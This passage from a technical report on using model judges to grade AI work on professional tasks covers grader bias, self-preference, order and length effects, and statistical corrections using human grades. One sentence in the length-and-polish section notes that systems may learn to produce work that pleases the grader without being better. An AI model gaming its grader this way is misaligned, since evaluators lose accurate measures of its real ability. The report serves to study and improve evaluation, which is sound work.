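A pass therefore depends on the limit, which the evaluator should publish with the result. It also depends on how much the experts agree. If they often disagree, each of them is a poor predictor of the others, and the test is easier for the model to pass. In the tax-law study, a mediocre judge might pass because the graders agreed so little. Like any overall measure of agreement, the test can also miss a judge's preference for one system. OpenAI had three experts grade each GDPval deliverable, so it already has the kind of data the test needs.

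### Separating the grader's effect from the system's

*Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a method for finding where a grader and the experts differ. The method fits a regression, an equation that predicts each verdict from who graded the deliverable and from features of the deliverable. Those features can include its length, the system that produced it or anything else that might influence a grader. The method works for scores and for pairwise comparisons.

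Suppose experts and an automated grader have graded work from two systems, with these pass rates:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40% | 40% |
| Automated grader | 50% | 65% |

The experts consider the systems equally good. The automated grader is more lenient with both, but especially with Y. A simple regression for these results is

log-odds of a pass = a + b × (system is Y) + c × (grader is automated) + d × (both).

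Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. The log-odds of a pass is the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Using this scale keeps the predicted chance of a pass between 0 and 100 per cent. In this example b is 0, because the experts see no difference between the systems. The grader's general leniency, c, is 0.41, and its extra leniency towards Y, d, is 0.62. General leniency raises every score but may leave the ranking unchanged. A large d is more serious, because it can put the wrong system first.

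The regression also estimates the uncertainty in d. With 100 runs per system, and treating the four pass rates as independent, the margin of error is about 0.80, so the true value could be zero even though the gap in the table looks large. With 400 runs per system, the margin is about 0.40 and the bias is fairly clear. The margin is usually narrower still if the experts and the automated grader score the same runs. The institute's version is Bayesian: it starts with a range of plausible values for each effect and updates it with the data, so the result shows how probable each possible size of the bias is.

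An evaluator who suspects that the grader rewards long documents can add length to the equation in the same way. Longer deliverables are sometimes better and experts may prefer them too, so it's useful to compare the grader with the experts. If the grader gives more credit for length than they do, that is a sign of bias. Because the regression uses the experts' verdicts as the standard, it can't detect a bias that the experts and the grader share.

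### What to publish

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemical and biological agents, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its grading requirements suit tests of AI on paid work just as well. If people grade, the report should describe who they are, how they grade and how often they agree. If a model grades, the report should name the underlying model and any changes to it, describe the grading process, and state whether anyone compared the grader with people or with other automated graders. The report should also give the number of test items, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

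These are minimum requirements, and McCaslin and colleagues note that they concern the quality of the reporting, not of the test itself. A report could meet the requirement on comparison by stating that no comparison was made. GDPval's paper does well by this standard because it names the model behind the grader and gives both agreement rates with their formula. The main gap in its reporting is how the grader was trained.

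For an evaluation of paid work, readers also need enough detail to recalculate the results. The evaluator should publish:

- how the runs in the validation sample were chosen, and which runs were left out and why
- the experts' occupations and instructions, and whether they knew which system had done the work
- the grader's exact model version, prompt, settings and tools
- a table of the experts' verdicts against the grader's for each system
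- the agreement between experts and between experts and the grader, with the formula, a margin of error and a statistic corrected for chance
- the agreement that a grader with one fixed answer would reach on the same sample

The most useful data to release are the individual verdicts, with one row for each pairing of deliverable and grader and the experts' names removed. Readers could use them to calculate kappa, run the alternative annotator test or fit a regression. For the Remote Labor Index, they could also use them to determine what the 94.4 per cent means.

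Evaluators can release the verdicts without releasing the tasks, which many keep private so that models can't train on them. If even the verdicts would reveal too much, an evaluator can show the details to an independent organisation and include its statement about them in the report, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for information too dangerous to publish.

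## Biases of model judges and ways to reduce them

An automated grader's agreement rate doesn't show whether its errors consistently favour certain outputs. Random errors mostly average out over hundreds of verdicts, but biases don't, and extra runs only make the wrong score look more precise. Model judges may favour their own output, deliverables presented in a particular position, long or polished work, and wrong answers that look right.

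### When a judge prefers its own work

A model that ranks its own answers first may simply write the best answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated deserved from undeserved self-preference using mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, which have known right answers. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models. The comparisons are informative when exactly one of the two answers was right.

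On the mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in these cases, that answer was right about 97 per cent of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own answer 86 per cent of the time.

Both figures can be true if the judge's own answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is right on each of 100 problems, and the judge picks its own 99 per cent of the time when that answer is right and 86 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If the rival is right on only four problems, the judge's model should win 96 comparisons and wins about 98. If the rival is right on 50, the judge's model should win 50 and wins about 92. At these rates, self-preference distorts the result more when the rival is about as good as the judge's model than when it is much weaker, and systems of similar ability are also the hardest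 to rank.

Not all of the 86 per cent is favouritism, because a judge that misunderstands a problem would probably also prefer another model's answer containing the same mistake.

### Adjusting for quality with human scores

Most professional work has no answer key, so researchers need another measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, and three people also scored each one. The core of their regression is

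judge's score = a + b × (human score) + c × (own answer) + d × (same family).

The last two brackets equal 1 if the judge or another model from its family wrote the answer, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to an unrelated model's, a self-preference of 0.25.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

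The human scores are a weaker standard than the paper's phrase "expert human annotations" suggests. They came from an in-house team trained on the scoring guidelines, and agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28 (1 is perfect). When human scores are noisy, the regression adjusts for only part of the real difference in quality, so a model that writes better answers can appear biased. This may explain some of the apparent bias of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models in the study.

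### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, 2026) avoided most of the human scoring by having GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 general requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10.

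Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, the same model judged pairs written by two other models, one of which the researchers had designated as the target. The bias is the difference between how often the model chose its own answer and how often it chose the target's.

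| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Chose the target in both orders | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Even among the 13 models that could reliably tell a good answer from a much worse one, only three had a bias of less than 8 points in either direction.

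The two studies also found opposite biases in Claude, with Sonnet 3.5 favouring its own work and Sonnet 4.5 undervaluing it. Their methods differ, but an evaluator can't assume that a new version of a judge has the same bias as the old one.

The equal-quality method has two weaknesses. Its threshold of 0.25 points is smaller than the average difference between the two scoring models when they scored the same answer, which was 0.54 points. Also, three experts who sorted some of the hardest cases by quality agreed with the automated classification of pairs about 80 per cent of the time.

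The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues claim. It corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for a judge's stylistic preferences. A judge that favors numbered lists and also writes them will often choose its own answers, while the target in the baseline is no more likely to contain a list than the answer beside it. Some of LongCat's 30.7 points could therefore come from a stylistic preference that other models share. An evaluator can check this by giving the same pairs to judges from other developers. If those judges choose LongCat's answers as often as LongCat does, self-preference does not explain the result.

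### Reducing self-preference

Yang and colleagues tried a remedy on four of the models that most favoured themselves. The judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of giving one overall verdict, and the winner was the answer chosen on a majority of the five. This reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average, but the average depends heavily on LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9 per cent. For the other three, the reduction works out at about 10 to 19 per cent, depending on how the researchers calculated the average.

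Giving accuracy one vote in five is also a poor rule for professional work. A valuation with the wrong discount rate could win four votes to one because it is longer, clearer and better organised. An evaluator who adopts this method should let a serious factual error decide the comparison.

Evidence is mixed on whether having a judge reason before its verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Yang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation sometimes made self-preference slightly worse. One possible reason for the difference is that reasoning helps a judge find mistakes, but two equally good answers may not contain any.

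Patwardhan and colleagues suspect self-preference in GDPval's GPT-5 grader, which agreed less with experts on capable OpenAI models. Low agreement alone doesn't prove self-preference, because the grader could also have been too harsh on those models or merely inconsistent. Comparing each system's win rate from experts with its win rate from the grader would distinguish these explanations.

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a developer whose systems aren't in the evaluation. This is often impossible, because the best judges are usually among the systems that people most want to compare.

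### Order of presentation

Judges sometimes choose a deliverable because it comes first or second. Yang and colleagues' baseline gives a rough idea of how often. It uses pairs of answers from models other than the judge, and either answer is equally likely to be the target, so a judge unaffected by order would choose the target in both orders about half the time. LongCat did so in 43.4 per cent of cases, which implies that its verdicts were consistent on about 87 per cent of pairs and changed with the order on the other 13 per cent. The same calculation gives reversal rates of 16 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 26 per cent for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 46 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. These were close comparisons, and verdicts should change less often when one deliverable is clearly better.

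Suppose a judge compares the outputs of systems X and Y on 100 tasks, once in each order. It prefers X both times on 48 tasks, Y both times on 32, and whichever output comes first on the remaining 20.

| How the evaluator presents the deliverables | X's win rate |
|---|---|
| X always first | 68% |
| X always second | 48% |
| Random order | 58% on average |
| Both orders, with a changed verdict counted as a tie | 58% |

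A fixed order can therefore change which system wins. Randomizing the order removes the bias but leaves 20 verdicts effectively random. Showing each pair in both orders removes that noise too, but costs twice as much. If the evaluator has plenty of other deliverables to compare, spending the money on new pairs in random order is more efficient. Using both orders is better when the set of deliverables is small and fixed.

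An evaluator who uses both orders should publish how often the verdict changes and the rule for combining the two verdicts. If a judge calls a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other, Chen and colleagues count the winner, while other researchers count any change as a tie. The same verdicts can therefore produce different tie rates.

### Length and polish

Longer deliverables can have an advantage under both comparisons and rubrics. In a comparison, a judge may take length as a sign of thoroughness. With a rubric, each extra paragraph is another chance to satisfy a criterion, and padding doesn't lower the score unless a criterion forbids it.

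People also care about presentation, so a preference for polished work isn't necessarily a bias. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to check its work, look at its pages as images and avoid excess words. The instructions eliminated the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs and raised its win rate with human graders by 5 percentage points. They also covered correctness, so not all of the gain came from better formatting.

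An evaluator can measure a judge's bias toward length or polish by making altered copies of finished work. To test for length bias, the evaluator might add two pages of repeated content to a legal memo. To test for polish bias, they might improve a spreadsheet's formatting but make one total wrong. Experts and the judge then compare each copy with the original. If experts prefer the padded memo in 10 per cent of comparisons and the judge prefers it in 40 per cent, the judge overrates padding.

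The easiest way to reduce a judge's bias towards long answers is to set a length limit in the brief, which code can enforce. Grading content and presentation separately, as in AA-Briefcase, also helps. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, Artificial Analysis adjusts the rubric score for length. For professional deliverables, such an adjustment should remove only the credit that experts wouldn't give for length. Otherwise, it will penalise work that is long for good reason.

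Systems may also learn to produce work that pleases the grader without being any better.

### Leniency towards wrong answers

A judge can't reliably reject a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 questions that finance professionals wrote and answered, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models each answered all 200 questions, and subject experts marked each answer correct or incorrect.

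In one question, a company leases telephones for two years. It pays $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each year, or $21,000 in total. The correct expense for the first nine months is $7,875, but a model might report $3,000 because that is all the company has paid by then. A judge that makes the same mistake would accept this answer.

Five of the models then acted as judges. Each had also answered the questions itself, so Krumdick and colleagues could compare its verdicts on questions it got right with its verdicts on questions it got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between GPT-4o and the human graders when GPT-4o graded one answer at a time.

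| What GPT-4o received with the answer | Questions it had got right | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer as the reference | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| A human expert's answer as the reference | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without the expert's answer, GPT-4o was little better than chance at grading questions it couldn't answer itself. Agreement rose to 0.81 once it had a correct reference, so the questions weren't too ambiguous to grade. The judges were also more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, and human references reduced this difference.

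A correct reference answer can matter more than a stronger judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could agree with people better when it had human references than GPT-4o did without them.

However, a wrong reference is worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with one that people had deliberately made wrong. Wrong references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote all 40 reference answers in the older benchmark, and 15 of them had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

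Experts can check references written by a model instead of writing every one, which usually takes less time. Using GPT-4o's answers as references, after people had confirmed they were correct, gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human references. Krumdick and colleagues warn that using a judge's own answers as references can increase its self-preference, so it is safer to have another developer's model write the draft.

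### Work at or beyond the judge's ability

The models in that study are old, and current judges can answer many of the questions that those models could not answer. But evaluators keep choosing harder tasks, and the systems under test improve along with the judges. When neither the judge nor the system can do a task, the judge may accept a mistake that it would also make. The judge may also reject a correct answer from a better system because it differs from the judge's own answer.

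For paid work, a rubric that states the necessary facts, like the one for the lease memo, can replace a reference answer. But even a specific rubric may not be enough if the judge can't check the evidence. In AA-Briefcase, the judge that applies the rubric receives the deliverable but not the source files it cites. Its instructions are to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail one merely because it can't open the source. An invented citation can therefore meet a criterion that requires a citation, unless another criterion specifies what the source contains.

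Before relying on a model as a judge, the evaluator should have that model attempt every task and have experts or code grade the results. If the model is one of the systems under test, these grades may already exist. The evaluator can then report the judge's agreement with experts separately for tasks the model completed and tasks it failed, and have experts do more of the grading on the tasks it failed. A correction based on human grades may fix the average score, but the judge's individual verdicts on those failed tasks remain unreliable.

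### What judge panels change

Artificial Analysis uses panels of model judges in AA-Briefcase to reduce bias towards work from a judge's own model or model family. Each panel contains a model from Anthropic, one from Google and one from OpenAI.

Suppose each judge adds 6 points to the win rate of systems from its own developer. If one of the three judges is drawn at random, an OpenAI system gains only 2 points on average against a system from DeepSeek, which has no judge on the panel. Against an Anthropic system, the biases of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges cancel out. The three developers with a judge on the panel therefore have no advantage over each other, but each still has a small advantage over developers without one.

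The evaluator can remove this advantage by excluding a judge from matches that involve its own developer's systems. But then Google's model alone would decide every match between OpenAI and Anthropic systems, and its biases would affect the result more.

Comparing the verdicts of the judges on such a panel is also a way to test for self-preference. If OpenAI's systems win 58 per cent of the matches that OpenAI's judge decides but 52 per cent of comparable matches under the other two judges, OpenAI's judge may be favouring its own company's systems. It may also be noticing real strengths that the other judges miss, so experts should grade some of the matches on which the judges disagree.

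A panel of model judges doesn't average out a bias that all its judges have, such as a preference for long documents, just as it doesn't average out shared mistakes on a rubric. The judges' agreement can also make the result look more reliable than it is.

Gaps in knowledge are nearly as hard to fix. Suppose each of three judges can't do 30 of 100 tasks. Even if their gaps are unrelated, there will be about 22 tasks that at least two of them can't do, and if they all fail the same tasks, there will be 30. A correct reference answer helps more on these tasks than extra judges do.

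## Correcting automated scores with a small number of human grades

An evaluator who knows how often an automated grader is wrong can correct the average score without correcting individual grades. This requires human grades for some of the runs, which a validation sample already supplies. One method estimates the true average from the machine average and the grader's error rates. Another takes the average difference between human and machine grades (human minus machine) on the runs that have both, and adds it to the machine average.

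### Working backwards from the error rates

Suppose 20 of every 100 deliverables are good, and a grader recognises 90 per cent of good work and 85 per cent of bad work. It passes 18 of the 20 good deliverables and 12 of the 80 bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of 30 per cent when the true rate is 20. Imperfect screening tests for disease have the same problem, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for them in 1978. If sensitivity is the share of good work that the grader passes and specificity is the share of bad work that it fails, then

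true pass rate = (reported pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example this gives (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75, or 20 per cent.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. It also measures how much the grader shrinks real differences. With a J of 0.75, an improvement from 20 to 40 per cent looks like one from 30 to 45. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that an imperfect judge overstates low scores and understates high ones. For this grader, false passes and false fails cancel out at a true pass rate of 60 per cent.

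### When the correction fails

The formula needs good estimates of both error rates, which are hard to get when one kind of work is rare. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried the correction on a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, there were only three human labels to estimate specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

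The margin of error also has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by simulation. It estimates sensitivity from 70 cases and specificity from 94, then recalculates the corrected score 10,000 times with slightly different error rates and a different sample of papers each time.

The correction fails more seriously when the grader's error rates differ between systems. Suppose an evaluator measures the error rates on system X and reuses them for system Y. Both systems have a true pass rate of 20 per cent, but Y's bad work looks more convincing, so the grader correctly fails only 75 per cent of it. The grader then passes 38 per cent of Y's work, which the formula corrects to 31 per cent. The raw scores put Y 8 points ahead of X, and the correction widens the gap to nearly 11 points because the formula divides it by J.

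*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a real case in which two older models answered biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 49 points, so an evaluator would have been confident in the wrong ranking. The judge's error rates actually differed between the models, with a J of 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma.

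These J values are low, but not unusually so. OpenAI's grader for GDPval agrees with experts about 66 per cent of the time, and a grader that was right that often on both good and bad work would have a J of 0.32.

There is also evidence that a judge's error rates change between systems on professional work. The Center for AI Safety's judge for the Remote Labor Index passed only 3.3 per cent of deliverables from the four systems used to set its pass mark, so it can't have passed more than about 3.4 per cent of their unacceptable work. For GPT-5.5, the judge's pass rate was nearly 12 percentage points above the human graders', so it must have passed at least 12 per cent of the unacceptable deliverables. Error rates measured on the earlier systems would therefore not have corrected GPT-5.5's score.

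Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between systems and its confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator shouldn't use shared error rates. If it includes zero, that is only weak evidence that shared error rates are safe. On mathematics questions, where the same two models were almost tied, the interval included zero, but correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

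### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, doesn't need the error rates. The evaluator draws some of a system's runs at random for people to grade and has the automated grader mark all of them. The estimate is

machine pass rate on the other runs + average of (human grade − machine grade) on the human-graded runs,

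where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Suppose experts pass 20 of 100 runs and the grader passes 30 of the same 100. The average difference is −10 points. If the grader passes 31 per cent of another 1,000 runs, the estimate is 21 per cent.

This is right on average however bad the grader is, but a bad grader makes it imprecise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, λ, which determines how much the machine grades count:

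human pass rate on the 100 + λ × (machine pass rate on the 1,000 − machine pass rate on the 100).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human grades. In the example, a weight of 0.52 gives 20 + 0.52 × (31 − 30), or about 20.5 per cent. With the best weight, the result is essentially never less precise than human grades alone, but the evaluator can estimate that weight only roughly from a small sample.

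The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth because of chance in the sampling. The grader with 90 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity gives the following results when the true pass rate is 20 per cent, with 100 runs graded by people and 1,000 graded only by machine:

1. **Human grades alone.** One pass-or-fail grade has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The standard error for 100 grades is √(0.16/100), or 4.0 points.
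2. **Unweighted.** The machine grades have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The grader wrongly passes 12 per cent of all runs and wrongly fails 2 per cent, so the difference between human and machine grades has a variance of 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10² = 0.13. The standard error is √(0.21/1,000 + 0.13/100), or 3.9 points.
3. **Weighted.** Both pass 18 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3) if their verdicts were unrelated. The covariance is therefore 0.12. The best weight is 0.12 / (0.21 × (1 + 100/1,000)), or 0.52. The standard error is √((0.16 − 0.52 × 0.12)/100), or 3.1 points.

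The square of the last figure is about 0.00098. Reaching the same precision with human grades alone would take about 164 of them (0.16/0.00098), so adding the machine grades improves precision as much as adding 64 human grades would.

For a grader that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of work, the reported pass rate is 23 per cent, the covariance is 0.144 and the best weight is 0.74. The standard error falls to 2.3 points, the same as about 299 human grades would give on their own. The table compares the methods, with the equivalent number of human grades in brackets.

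| Method | 90% sensitivity, 85% specificity | 95% on both |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human grades alone | 4.0 points (100) | 4.0 points (100) |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the same 100 runs | 5.0 points (64) | 2.8 points (199) |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | 3.9 points (106) | 2.6 points (239) |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 3.1 points (164) | 2.3 points (299) |

With the weaker grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than using the human grades alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues find that, even with unlimited machine grades, Rogan–Gladen is more precise than human grades alone only if the grader is right at least 85 per cent of the time, assuming it is equally accurate on good and bad work.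 They tested seven graders on votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough.

Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because it allows for changes in the pass rate. Suppose the 100 human grades come from an older system that succeeded half the time. The automated grader would have passed 52.5 per cent of that system's work, which is 2.5 points too high. Subtracting 2.5 points from the new system's automated score of 30 per cent gives 27.5 per cent, while Rogan–Gladen still gives the correct 20 per cent if the grader's error rates haven't changed. Evaluators who can have humans grade some of the new system's own work don't need to assume this, so weighted prediction-powered inference is the better default.

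### How many human grades a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

The first shows that no unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate, whose precision depends on the correlation, ρ, between human and machine grades. With any number of machine grades added, 100 human grades are worth at most 100/(1 − ρ²) human grades alone. For the two graders in the table, the limits are 175 and 373. With the weaker grader, 1,000 machine grades bring the value to 164, so paying for a million more would add at most 11.

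The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds. Suppose a system succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and the judge makes 10 mistakes. If the judge catches all 10 failures, its mistakes are all good deliverables that it failed, so half of its 20 failing verdicts are wrong. Combining such a judge's scores with 100 human grades can't give a more precise estimate than 200 human grades would give alone.

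A better judge raises the limit. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, 100 human grades could be worth up to 800.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the savings were below the limit of one half, and often far below it, except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

The theorem assumes that:

- the human and machine grades are both pass or fail
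- the method is unbiased, meaning right on average
- the evaluator chooses the human-graded runs at random, and all of them come from the system being scored
- the judge is no more accurate than the system

For professional deliverables, the first assumption holds for all-pass scores and for the Remote Labor Index. It holds only roughly for GDPval, because experts can call a tie. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, but only for prediction-powered inference. The second and third assumptions depend on the evaluator's choices.

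The fourth condition is that the judge agrees with people no more often than the system succeeds. The limit also applies if the judge agrees with people no more often than the system fails, because swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" doesn't change the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The limit can therefore cover difficult professional work, where nearly everything fails and a judge can easily agree with people more often than the system succeeds. To check, the evaluator can compare the judge's error rate with the share of the rarer verdict. If the error rate is at least as high, the judge can save at most half the human grades.

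On the Remote Labor Index, people accepted 6.25 per cent of GPT-5.5's deliverables. The judge's pass rate was nearly 12 points higher, so it misgraded at least that share of them and the limit applies. Even if the judge passed every deliverable that people accepted, combining its scores with 100 human grades would give an estimate no more precise than 144 human grades alone.

On GDPval, the best system in February won or tied 74 per cent of the time and lost the other 26 per cent. The automated grader disagrees with experts about 34 per cent of the time, which is more often than the best system loses. If we ignore ties, the limit therefore applies, and adding a grader that was right 66 per cent of the time on both wins and losses would make 100 human grades only as informative as about 109 human grades alone.

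In APEX-Agents, the judge was wrong on 1.5 per cent of criteria. "Met" was the rarer verdict, at 28 per cent. The limit doesn't apply here, and 100 human grades combined with the judge's scores could give as precise an estimate as about 1,400 human grades alone. That figure is optimistic because it treats criteria from the same task as independent.

Dorner and colleagues recognise this exception and expect larger savings where judging is much easier than doing the task. A specific rubric makes judging easier, so an automated judge saves least on work that nobody can reduce to criteria. That work is also the most expensive for people to grade.

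### Voting, vetoes and regression

The theorem doesn't cover methods that borrow human grades from other systems. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the National University of Singapore, tried this with feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. They had 14 models write feedback and then judge whether all 14 models' feedback was valid. People checked the feedback from six of the models and found between 86.5 and 95.4 per cent of it valid. As judges, the models usually recognised more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback.

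| Method | Largest error in a system's score |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, 8 of 14 | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Minority veto, in which any 4 of 14 judges can reject | 2.8 points |
| Regression using human grades for five systems | 1.2 points |

The team's project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, reports an error of 14.8 for the majority vote and 2.8 for the veto. But most of the majority vote's error came from missing or wrongly formatted verdicts. After the team repaired some of these, its error was 4.8, still higher than the veto's 2.8. The veto also has a practical advantage, because missing verdicts hardly affect it.

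The veto's accuracy also depends on nearly all the feedback being valid. It correctly identified 95.5 per cent of valid feedback but only 30.9 per cent of invalid feedback, so the two kinds of error cancel out when about 94 per cent of the feedback is valid. Five of the six systems were close to that level. For a system whose feedback was valid half the time, the veto would give a score of about 82 per cent. The researchers also chose the threshold of four judges using the same six systems on which they reported the veto's error.

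The regression is a version of Rogan–Gladen with many judges. It treats each system's true score and each judge's sensitivity and specificity as unknowns, and fits them to all 196 combinations of system and judge. The human grades keep the solution close to known results. The largest error was 15.8 points without them, but the regression matched the best vote once one system had been graded by humans.

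The fall in error from 14.8 to 1.2 points makes the regression look better than it is. The researchers got 1.2 by predicting each of the six systems' scores from the other five and averaging the errors, while 2.8 is the largest of six errors. On the same averaged measure, guessing each score as the mean of the other five, without looking at any of the system's feedback, would give an error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, which is still useful.

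The team spent about 200 person-hours grading roughly 5,000 pieces of feedback from the five systems it added to an earlier dataset, or less than two and a half minutes per piece. At GDPval's rate of over an hour per comparison, the same number of grades would take more than 5,000 hours. Jain and colleagues also make what they call a strong assumption, that each judge's error rates are the same for every system. This assumption clearly failed for the Remote Labor Index judge, so an evaluator of professional work should test the regression on some new human grades before using it for a new system.

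### Choosing which runs people grade

The evaluator can start with a small pilot to estimate how closely the automated grader's scores follow the experts' scores, then calculate how many human grades they need for the desired precision. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this calculation. With the grader from the first example and 1,000 runs graded only by machine, the evaluator needs about 162 human grades to reach a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 256 without the automated grader.

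A random sample is the simplest choice, but it spends most of the experts' time on work that the grader has already rejected, usually correctly. In the example, experts would agree with only 60 per cent of the grader's passes, but with 97 per cent of its fails. The passes are harder to predict, so they deserve more than their share of human grades. The evaluator can sort the runs by the grader's verdict, draw a random sample from each pile and calculate

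0.30 × (share of machine passes that experts pass) + 0.70 × (share of machine fails that experts pass).

The best division of 100 human grades is about 56 for runs the machine graded as passes and 44 for runs it graded as fails, whereas a random sample would contain 30 and 70 on average. If the machine has graded 1,100 runs in total, this division lowers the standard error from 3.1 to 2.8 points, which is equivalent to using about 211 random human grades alone. That exceeds the limit of 175 with unlimited machine grades, which applies only when every run is equally likely to be selected for human grading.

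Humans should grade some of the rejected deliverables as well as the passes. In the example, grading only the passes would give a score of 18 per cent instead of 20, because it would miss the good work that the automated grader had rejected. A sample of 44 rejected deliverables would include only one or two good ones, so the evaluator should calculate the margin of error with a method suited to small counts.

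Lee and colleagues propose a similar division for Rogan–Gladen. After a pilot with about 10 good and 10 bad deliverables, the evaluator grades more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. This method beats an equal split, but in the example it calls for about 74 bad and 26 good deliverables, which is no better than an average random sample of 80 bad and 20 good. It is also harder to carry out, because the evaluator doesn't know which deliverables are good before grading them.

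Jain and colleagues suggest concentrating human grading on the runs where the judges disagree most. This keeps the score unbiased only if every run has a known chance of selection and the evaluator weights the grades accordingly. Suppose judges disagree on 200 of 1,000 runs, and experts grade half of those and a tenth of the rest. Each grade on a disputed run then counts for two runs, and each other grade counts for 10. Without these weights, disputed runs would count too much toward the score, because they make up only a fifth of the runs but more than half of the 180 human grades.

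To compare systems, people should grade each system's work on the same tasks, so that a difficult task affects every system. They should also follow the procedure used for the official score. If that score uses the majority verdict of three experts, a single expert's grade is not a substitute, because one person may be systematically more lenient than a majority.

All these methods treat the human grades as the truth, so any fault in the grades carries over into the corrected scores. *EuroExec* (2026), an evaluation of AI systems on executive decisions, warns that a different group of graders would have produced different numbers, and that adding new models becomes impractical once the organisation loses access to the original experts. An evaluator who expects to score new systems should reserve some of the experts' hours for them. If the group of experts changes, the new experts should regrade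 some of the old deliverables.

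## Moving from manual to automated evaluation in stages

Even with a good correction method, experts still have to grade part of each new system's work. How much they have to grade depends on the evidence that the grader's errors are small and don't change from one system to the next. That evidence builds up slowly, so an evaluator can hand over the grading in three stages:

- **Parallel grading:** people grade everything, and the machine grades the same work.
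- **Sampling:** the machine grades everything, and people regrade a random sample and the disputed cases.
- **Auditing:** the machine grades everything, and people check it at intervals.

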